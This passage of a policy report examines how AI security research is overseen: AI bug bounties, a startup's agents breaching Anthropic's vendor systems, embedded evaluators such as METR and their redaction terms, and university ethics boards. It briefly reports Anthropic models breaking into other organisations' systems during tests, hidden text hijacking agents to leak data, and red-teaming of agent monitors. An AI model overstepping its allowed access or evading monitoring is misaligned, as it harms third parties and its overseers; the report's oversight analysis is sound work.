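OpenAI drew a similar line in March 2026 when it announced a Safety Bug Bounty for forms of misuse that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, hidden text that takes control of someone's AI agent and makes it leak their private information. Such an attack must work at least half the time, which is a sensible threshold because these systems behave differently from one attempt to the next. Rewards go up to $7,500 for severe flaws that researchers can reproduce consistently and know how to mitigate, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty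 Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

This programme also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks in its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join. In the public programme, it may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

Requiring a remedy is reasonable in a programme meant to produce repairs, but it excludes jailbreaks that nobody knows how to fix, and those are the hardest to make publication decisions about. The invented security firm that jailbroke eight of ten chatbots would not find much guidance in either company's public bounty terms about whether to publish its prompts.

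### What Cathedral reached

Four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral only months before it tested Anthropic. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report on the test and published its story on 26 October 2026. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarized the story the same day, and *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gave a longer account.

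The agents entered through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for tasks such as administration and sales. According to Cathedral's draft, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic said that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records.

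Anthropic also said that the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Cathedral disputes this. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model. The intrusion was serious for Anthropic's employees and business contacts, but by Anthropic's account it did not expose the company's most valuable technology.

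The two companies also gave different times for the intrusion. Cathedral reported less than 12 hours, while Anthropic said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the vendors' products. Cathedral's figure can be correct if it covers only the successful part of the test. It is a useful warning about how quickly attackers can exploit a weak supplier, but it is misleading as a measure of how long Anthropic as a whole resisted the attack.

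An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, "and we shut off their access the same day" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). "The same day" could mean the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If these were several days apart, the monitoring would look effective only if Anthropic shut off access on the day of the first alert. Anthropic then disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a repair. It also informed federal officials and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

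Sources give different dates for the disclosure. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives 26 October, and Ifeng's opening sentence gives 29 October, three days after the *Post* published the story. Both dates probably refer to news coverage. Ifeng also reports that Cathedral says it disclosed the findings through the testing programme earlier in October and notified the vendors, which it has not publicly named.

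### Which rules were in dispute

Anthropic's two main complaints were that Cathedral had broken the programme's rules and had not disclosed all its activity, and that it had overstated what the findings meant for national security. Yildirim treats the incomplete disclosure as the broken rule, while Ifeng lists it alongside a more general failure to comply. Neither outlet identifies a particular clause.

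The closest match in the May terms is the duty to report any data that researchers come across by accident. The terms also call for detailed reports with steps that Anthropic can reproduce, but they do not expressly require a complete log of everything a researcher tried. Cathedral probably broke the rules if it left out files that its agents had opened, but the case against it is weaker if it left out some failed attempts on other systems.

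Cathedral replied that it had kept access to data to the "absolute minimum", in line with good practice in security research. This does not answer the complaint about reporting, because someone can open very few files and still fail to mention one of them. Even minimal access may also break the rule on data, because the terms allow researchers to read stored messages only by accident, and agents that are looking for a way to sensitive information do not find it entirely by accident. Still, a company that wants proof of a serious flaw can hardly object if a researcher looks at one message to confirm it, so the number of messages the agents opened matters more than whether they opened any.

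AI agents make this harder to control because an agent may read hundreds of records before its operator notices, while a person who sees a salary table can close it at once. Cathedral could have limited the risk by having its agents stop at the first sign of private data and wait for a person to decide whether they should continue. The published accounts do not describe what limits it set. Anthropic's terms should require such a precaution, but do not, even though a researcher can now run many agents at once.

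Cathedral's choice of target raises another difficulty. Anthropic's February 2025 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that other companies own or operate, and tells researchers to follow those companies' rules. An older programme on HackerOne had the same exclusion, but Anthropic (2026) closed that programme in May 2026 and sent researchers to the bounty. The bounty's general terms do not repeat the exclusion, and its $100 reward for repairs by third parties suggests that Anthropic expects some reports about outside software. By contrast, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's bounty, when it began in 2023, explicitly covered confidential company information exposed through vendors such as Salesforce and Google Workspace.

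Even clear permission from Anthropic might not have been enough. A company can let researchers into its own account with a vendor, but it can't authorize an attack on the vendor's servers, which may hold other customers' data. By custom among security researchers, Cathedral would have needed the vendors' consent to test software on their machines. Anthropic follows a similar rule in its own research, testing closed-source software only with appropriate authorization.

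Cathedral may have had the most trouble complying with the confidentiality clause. A draft of its report reached the *Post*, and a senior official said the report had circulated within the government. If Cathedral shared the report without Anthropic's written confirmation, it broke the terms. But neither company has said publicly whether Anthropic gave that confirmation, and officials also heard about the intrusion from Anthropic. Read literally, the clause would even have stopped Cathedral from warning the vendors who had to repair the software.

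| Issue | Anthropic's complaint in the press | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reporting | Cathedral did not disclose all its activity | Anthropic's access logs, compared with Cathedral's report |
| Access to private data | No separate complaint | A record of every file the agents opened or saved |
| Testing vendors' software | No complaint | The bounty's list of permitted targets and any consent from the vendors |
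| Confidentiality | No complaint | Any written permission to share the findings |
| Danger to national security | Cathedral overstated it | An assessment by experts with no stake in either company |

No clause covers the last complaint. Researchers can exaggerate the danger or describe it accurately whether or not they follow the rules.

### Interested parties and an outside reader

Cathedral stood to gain from an alarming account, because it sells protection against this kind of attack. Investors had put in $160 million and valued the company at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently hired it for cybersecurity work. The administration was also working with Cathedral on exercises that simulate conflicts over AI. People familiar with the test said Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers, which is a respectable aim but also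 one that serves its business.

Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, had been chief data officer at the Pentagon, which put Anthropic on a list of companies barred from federal systems after Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Yildirim notes that Kliger was reportedly involved in that dispute. Cathedral should have expected people to question its motives, though this history does not make the findings false.

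The government was not a neutral audience either, since the administration was buying Cathedral's services and had quarrelled with Anthropic. An unnamed senior official told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could carry out such an intrusion, the Chinese might not be far behind.

Anthropic had its own reasons to play down the intrusion. Businesses and governments trust it with private data, and an employee who resigned publicly in September had criticized its reliance on ordinary commercial software. Its claim that the researchers never reached the model weights depends on internal records that outsiders cannot easily inspect. But it volunteered that the affected systems held customers' contact details, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to make the incident look small.

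The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, to read the draft. He said the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, many companies struggle to manage the risks of outside software connected to their systems, but Anthropic could have done better.

Stamos was well qualified to judge this and had not taken part in the test. But he is Cognition's chief information security officer, and its AI coding tools compete with Anthropic's. Cognition might benefit if customers doubted Anthropic's security, though it also buys software from vendors and could suffer the same embarrassment. His verdict was moderate and fits what Anthropic had already admitted, so there is little reason to think his job distorted it. It would still have been better to choose a university researcher or add a second reader without ties to the industry.

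A draft report was also a poor basis for settling the main dispute. Readers can tell whether the flaws it describes are serious, but not whether it omits some of what the agents did. Checking that would require comparing the report with both companies' logs, and a newspaper's deadline leaves little time for that.

### Whether the public should have known

If Anthropic is right that Cathedral did not report everything, it could refuse to pay, deny Cathedral the safe harbor and perhaps sue. These penalties would not determine whether the public needed to hear about the intrusion.

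There was a good case for publishing something. By the time the story appeared, Anthropic had closed the route and the vendors had confirmed their repairs. Cathedral did not name the vendors, so an attacker would learn little from the coverage except that business software can be a weak point. The coverage also gave other companies a reason to check their own suppliers. People whose salaries or contact details were in those systems had some claim to know too, although Anthropic could have told them directly.

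Withholding the vendors' names also meant that companies could not tell from the coverage whether they used the affected products, even though Cathedral's draft called the findings "a wake-up call for every company in America". The vendors could notify their customers privately, and once the repairs were complete, naming the products would probably have helped defenders more than attackers.

The case for alarm was weaker. The unnamed official compared what Anthropic holds to nearly weapons-grade nuclear material, but the agents had not reached the models. Their success does suggest that a foreign intelligence service could read some of Anthropic's internal discussions, which is worrying in itself.

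Anthropic's terms would not have produced a better decision. Under the May rules, Anthropic could delay publication indefinitely by not replying, even after a fix. Most companies that want to keep researchers' goodwill would not do this, but a company is most tempted to delay when the finding is most embarrassing. A deadline would help, such as the 90 days that several security firms allow. Letting someone outside the company shorten the deadline when users are in danger, or extend it when a fix is difficult, would be better still.

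### Proposals for a wider safe harbor

Cathedral had wealthy investors and government customers. A student who finds a jailbreak may have neither, and could reasonably keep quiet rather than risk a lawsuit or a banned account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage this kind of research. The terms are meant to prevent misuse, but testing a model's safeguards often requires doing what the terms forbid.

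They proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits if the researchers followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming this protection, a company could let independent institutions such as universities approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. They did not think companies' own access programmes were a good enough substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

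Anthropic's bounty offers only part of this, because its safe harbor does not mention account suspensions and may not cover jailbreaks. A company can fairly object that it can't wait for a committee before suspending a suspicious account, such as one used to ask its model about weapons. A fast appeal would meet most of that objection, since the company could suspend accounts first and reverse any mistakes afterwards.

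In their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues widened the proposal. They called for standard reports and rules of conduct for people who find flaws in AI. They also wanted companies to accept reports about much more than ordinary security, with legal protection for the researchers. Finally, they proposed a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected, which some of them later tried to build with FLARE-AI.

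In January 2026, HackerOne turned some of these ideas into terms that companies can adopt, called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. HackerOne says the framework aligns with the recommendations of the 2025 paper, among others. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to protect people who study unintended behaviour in AI systems as well as conventional security flaws. It builds on HackerOne's earlier "gold standard" safe harbor and on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law.

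The Justice Department's policy concerns federal prosecution, while a company's promise not to sue prevents a lawsuit by that company. Neither would necessarily protect a researcher from a third party, such as a vendor whose software the researcher went through to reach Anthropic's data.

It is harder to tell how far the AI companies have adopted the new framework. HackerOne lists Anthropic's older disclosure programme as covered by the gold standard. For the bounty that replaced it, the entries for both the gold standard and the AI safe harbor were blank in May 2026. Perhaps nobody had filled them in, but a researcher deciding whether to test a model would want a clear answer first.

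## Evaluators inside AI companies and the company's right to redact

Anthropic gave six people from METR company laptops, office space and access to its internal tools in the same month that it accused Cathedral of breaking its rules. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether developers might lose control of their advanced AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) calls this arrangement "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

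Evaluators inside AI companies, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, see much that the public cannot and then publish their conclusions. In return for this access, the company reads each report before publication and can redact material it wants to keep confidential. As in a bug bounty, the company under test reviews the research, but METR could negotiate its terms, while a bounty hunter has to accept the company's posted terms.

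Anthropic invited evaluators because it cannot publish all the evidence about the safety of its models. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. An evaluator can read this material and tell everyone else what it implies.

### What each company agreed to

OpenAI's terms vary by evaluator. The table below uses those in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab due to start work at OpenAI in December 2026. Anthropic's terms come from its announcement, which a Ukrainian news report quotes at length (*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов, 2026).

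| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report in advance |
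| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and can say publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions |

The information Anthropic can redact includes customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models. OpenAI's categories are much broader because they cover non-public information, which is almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. The general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow the company to ask its evaluators to delay publication. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, so the public report will not mention that model even if it turns out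 to be the most worrying.

However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People other than the executives whose work Transluce is assessing will therefore read the full report, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps office rumours out of the report, but OpenAI could use it to keep out an awkward fact by not confirming it. Apollo's remedy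 is to tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the programme but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

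Anthropic gives METR more access and wider rights to publish than it gives two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

### METR's review of October 2026

In August, Anthropic wrote a report on the risks from its own models, with a full version for internal use and a redacted public version that kept part of the evidence secret. Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR assessed this argument from the internal version in its 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

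Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great damage. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

Anthropic removed nothing from the review. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. The important redactions were in Anthropic's own report, whose public version left out some examples that METR had read. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that these examples had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know from this that the public report makes the monitoring look too good, but they can't tell by how much.

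The review did not use the new access. METR had agreed to do the review before the October announcement, under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or cut any part. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied entirely on the internal report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its models without testing the models themselves. To Anthropic's credit, it let such a critical review appear when it could have stopped it. But one example can't show what Anthropic would have done with a worse verdict, or whether METR would have been more critical if Anthropic had no veto.

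### A report without most of its evidence

METR used far more access for an assessment it published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its team inside Anthropic did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees and interviewed staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

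At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. The project began in August, so older terms may have applied, but the first big report from inside the company did not test the narrower right.

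The public still learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers in the internal version to calculate a figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

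Outsiders cannot check the redacted part of METR's work. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made the work hard for others to verify and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

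### Why this is only partly ethics review

A company's check of a draft for confidential information partly overlaps with an ethics review. If Anthropic removes customer data, it protects people who never agreed to take part, and removing a working jailbreak protects people whom an attacker might harm. But the person checking for secrets has no particular reason to ask whether the evaluators behaved well or whether the public needs to know about a danger.

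Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and White adds in the letter that the information is highly commercially sensitive. Helping rivals catch up would cost Anthropic money, and it might also be dangerous if Anthropic is right that the industry is moving too fast. The same redaction serves both commercial and safety aims, so an outsider can't tell which one motivated it. A reviewer without a stake would at least have asked whether some of the evidence could appear in a less revealing form. METR and Anthropic may have discussed this, but the decision was Anthropic's.

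Suppose an evaluator at one of the eight chatbot makers in the earlier example had found the jailbreak. The maker could redact the prompts, which would make its users safer. But the other seven makers need those prompts to build a defence, and their competitor has little reason to insist that they get them. An ethics reviewer would probably consider the needs of those seven first.

### What the access is worth

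Despite these limits, embedded evaluators can find problems that other reviewers would see too late or not at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested a model only shortly before its release, when its developer may already have been using it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which nobody can learn by prompting a finished chatbot.

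METR has done red-teaming of this kind. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A researcher could not lawfully have run either test without the company's invitation.

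Even preparing for an outside review can help. In July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), but the search had missed some transcripts. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts this and reports that a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

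Evaluators also have to take a lot on trust. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of the transcripts, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review them. Six people from METR could check a sample and test the search method, but they could not read all 9.2 million.

### Independence without payment

Money is not the main threat to METR's independence. METR relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating after a dispute with Anthropic. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, which would be expensive to replace.

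Future access is a more serious problem. SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, makes the harshest case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

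The comparison with accountants is fair, although few people outside the AI companies have the skills to evaluate their work, and many of them know each other. METR's record is the best answer to Gyges. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please AI companies probably would not have called Anthropic's report far from adequate, or told readers that the company had removed most of the best evidence. It is harder to rule out a subtler influence, such as a habit of giving former colleagues and friends the benefit of the doubt.

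Transluce's position is more delicate because it will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to a second assessment. It intends to return in early 2027 for this fuller assessment, with broader access, but the two have not settled the details. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for staff who will see trade secrets, but it gives the company some say over who assesses it.

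### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have responded mostly by promising to disclose the conditions they work under. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will set out its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators do the same, readers could easily see which teams worked under a company veto.

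METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader who sees no black bars can't know whether anything is missing. In its review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, the first of which was their scope.

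Disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust a report, but it does not replace the missing evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could read the same secret file and disagree. Financial auditors, by contrast, can apply widely known accounting rules. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

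Anthropic could answer part of this objection by letting a second evaluator read the redacted evidence under the same promise of secrecy and publish whether it agrees with METR. Rivals would learn nothing new, and Byrne's committee would have two opinions to compare. Someone other than Anthropic should choose the second evaluator.

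## Boards that review before the experiment: Stanford and federated review boards

Evaluators inside AI companies mostly study models that already exist. Two designs from universities bring reviewers in earlier, while an experiment is still a plan and researchers can easily change it. Stanford University has run one since 2020 for researchers seeking its grants for AI projects. The other, a network of ethics boards for computing research, still appears to be a proposal.

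### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers dangers to society that an ordinary institutional board ignores. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, who help run the ESR, write in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025) that the United States is the only country that prohibits research ethics committees from considering a study's downstream consequences. They would rather build a separate review than give more work to already overburdened boards.

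The founders wanted to reach researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that most AI research at Stanford went ahead without review by the institutional board, but that researchers often seek funding. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) therefore agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the ethics review.

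In a statement of at least a page, applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give a principle for reducing those risks and explain how their project will apply it. The ESR added this second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) judges the science first and sends only the proposals it wants to fund to the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a faculty panel. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one who knows the broad field and one from a different discipline, such as philosophy or sociology. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It then recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond. The panel's first comments are anonymous and its chairs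 handle later exchanges, so reviewers don't have to argue directly with colleagues. HAI makes the final decision and can overrule the panel.

### What the first year showed

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The panel asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and three of the small ones went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project, so the first year can't show whether it would stop a dangerous one, though at least one member had wanted to veto several. On 26 of the 35 small grants, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

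One of these teams made an argument that jailbreak researchers also use. It was developing AI to analyse remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and admitted that authoritarian governments might use it for mass surveillance, but reasoned that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panel replied that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would prefer other data. Yet it let the project through without asking the team to respond.

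Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of the respondents said the ESR had influenced their design. The 95% confidence interval, given on Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, is 37% to 77%, so the true share could easily be below half. All the respondents said they would submit to the ESR again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

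In interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project, and one of them was considering making privacy the main research question. Another researcher could not act on the panel's comments about data collection because the data had already been collected, even though the review took place at the funding stage.

Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. The survey also recorded opinions, so it can't show that any project did less harm. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hardest part, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the dangers. A jailbreak researcher would need the same help in deciding whether to print a prompt.

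### Stanford's review since then

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the HAI projects, second only to bias at 80%.

In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the ESR's instructions, they realized someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions than the team had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate and came back for more advice. The ESR then began to develop a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This case is the best evidence that review at the planning stage can help with research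 attackers might use, although the account is the ESR's own.

Stanford HAI still required the review in 2026. In its *2026 Seed Grants* call, it asked for a one-page ethics statement with each application for up to $75,000.

### A network of boards for security research

Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues proposed their network in a 2024 paper, *Don't Patch the Researcher, Patch the Game*. They argue that ethics review depends too much on where a researcher works. In Sweden, national authorities must approve some research, while a computer scientist elsewhere may have only voluntary guidelines to follow, or may have no committee to ask.

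TU Braunschweig's *Responsible research* (2025), a press release from Dirksen's university, describes how the federated boards would work. Ethics committees at different institutions would join a network with a central office. A researcher would send the office a project plan during the design phase. The office would assign the plan to a panel at random, after taking account of technical specialism, subject knowledge and reliability. The panel would help improve the plan and then certify it, and the researcher could show the certificate to a conference or funder. A partly public database would record some of the decisions.

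Stanford's reviewers, like those on ordinary boards, work for the same university as the researchers. Random assignment could solve this problem. A network could also let universities share the few people who understand attacks on AI, since a small university may have none. The public database would give authors and reviewers past decisions to consult, which they now lack.

TU Braunschweig gives no deadline for the panel's answer and mentions no trial. Hantke and colleagues still described the idea as a proposal in 2026. The security researchers they interviewed mostly liked a simpler version, a single ethics committee for the four leading conferences. But universities in different countries are subject to different laws, so a certificate from one might not satisfy another.

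Germany has a partial precedent. A progress report from DFG, the country's main research funder, lists local committees for ethics in security-relevant research and a forum that connects them. But running a forum is much easier than persuading a university to accept a decision made elsewhere.

A single institution can act sooner. Michely (2026) reports in *Ethical responsibility is an integral part of academic freedom* that two philosophers have been building a Research Ethics Office at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, since July 2024. They have worked with two CISPA professors to set up a review board. Such a board should understand security research well, but its members would again be judging their colleagues.

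### Questions for a board to ask

A board also needs to know what to ask. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review* (Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella, 2023) presents a short questionnaire written for the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The first question is whether a project involves security or online privacy, and it includes examples because inexperienced researchers tend to assume that theirs doesn't. Five more questions follow, applied to AI red-teaming in the right-hand column.

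| Twente's question, in brief | Likely answer for a jailbreak study |
|---|---|
| Could you find weaknesses in existing systems? | Yes, since that is the purpose |
| Will you experiment with malicious software or real-world attacks? | Unclear, because a prompt is not software but may be an attack |
| Will you involve other people's machines on the internet? | Yes for a commercial chatbot, no for a model on the researcher's own computer |
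| Might you accidentally discover illegal or dangerous behaviour? | Possibly, for example if the model reveals private data |
| How will you handle these issues and disclose any flaws? | The researcher should name the companies to notify and say what happens if they have no fix |

The five questions overlap on purpose. A researcher may wrongly answer no to the question about accidental discoveries, but a reviewer with enough expertise will know to ask again after seeing that the experiment uses machines on the open internet. None of the five questions directly covers what the researcher intends to publish, so a board that reviews jailbreak studies should add one that does.

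### Findings that nobody planned for

A jailbreak researcher expects to find flaws but can't know in advance how serious they will be or who can fix them. A board can approve the experiment and make the researcher decide beforehand when to stop, whom to notify and what data never to keep, but it can't sensibly approve the publication of prompts that don't exist yet.

Twente's disclosure procedure applies once a researcher has found a flaw. The researcher notifies the company in a friendly tone, proposes a publication date and offers to negotiate. If nobody replies, the researcher sends reminders after 21 and 60 days and contacts the software's distributors, such as an app store. If the flaw is still not fixed by the agreed date, for example after 90 days, the researcher may publish, or extend the deadline if circumstances justify it. Supervisors are responsible for flaws that their students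 find, and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre can help with difficult cases.

This procedure works better than leaving a student to improvise, but it has the same weakness as other deadlines when a jailbreak has no fix. A researcher can tell only the affected users, or publish a limited account first and the full one later. The procedure has no criteria for choosing between these options, and someone still has to decide whether to publish the full account at all.

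### A second look before publication

If the security firm in the earlier example had taken its plan to a board before testing the 10 chatbots, the board could have checked what the raters would be told, questioned the need for 20,000 queries to live services and asked for a contact at each maker. But before the experiment, it could not have known that the jailbreak would work on eight chatbots or that three of the makers would never manage to block it, and those facts matter most to the decision about the prompts.

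The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended in 2022 that ethics committees review high-risk AI research at several stages. For a jailbreak study, the second review should happen before anyone posts a preprint. The original reviewers could do it fairly quickly because they would already know the project and would mainly need to read the findings, the companies' replies and the passages that might help an attacker.

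Stanford's review has no such step. Bernstein and colleagues hoped to get an update on each project from its annual report to the funder. The 2026 call requires a final report, including a list of publications, 30 days after the project ends. By then, any dangerous prompts could already be online.

A second review would also need some means of enforcement, since the Zurich committee's advice was ignored. One useful model is the European Research Council, which in complex cases writes researchers' promises about reducing harm into the grant agreement, according to Waeiss and colleagues. A researcher who had promised not to publish prompts without a second review would then break a contract by posting them without one.

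### Confidential targets

Some red-teamers test unreleased models under agreements that forbid them to discuss the work. Sending the plan to a central office and then to reviewers at another university could break such an agreement. A reviewer might also advise a competitor of the model's developer, and an entry in a public database could reveal that a company was worried about a particular weakness.

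The network could manage most of this. Reviewers at the planning stage need to know what kind of system the researchers will attack and with what precautions, but they rarely need the maker's name. The database could leave the name out until the flaw is fixed. The second review is harder because the reviewers have to see the prompts and know who has been warned. They would need a duty of confidentiality like the one USENIX introduced for 2027, and the company would have to permit the review in its agreement with the testers. If the company refused, the researchers would have no outside review, or one so vague that the certificate meant little.

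### The cost in time and reviewers

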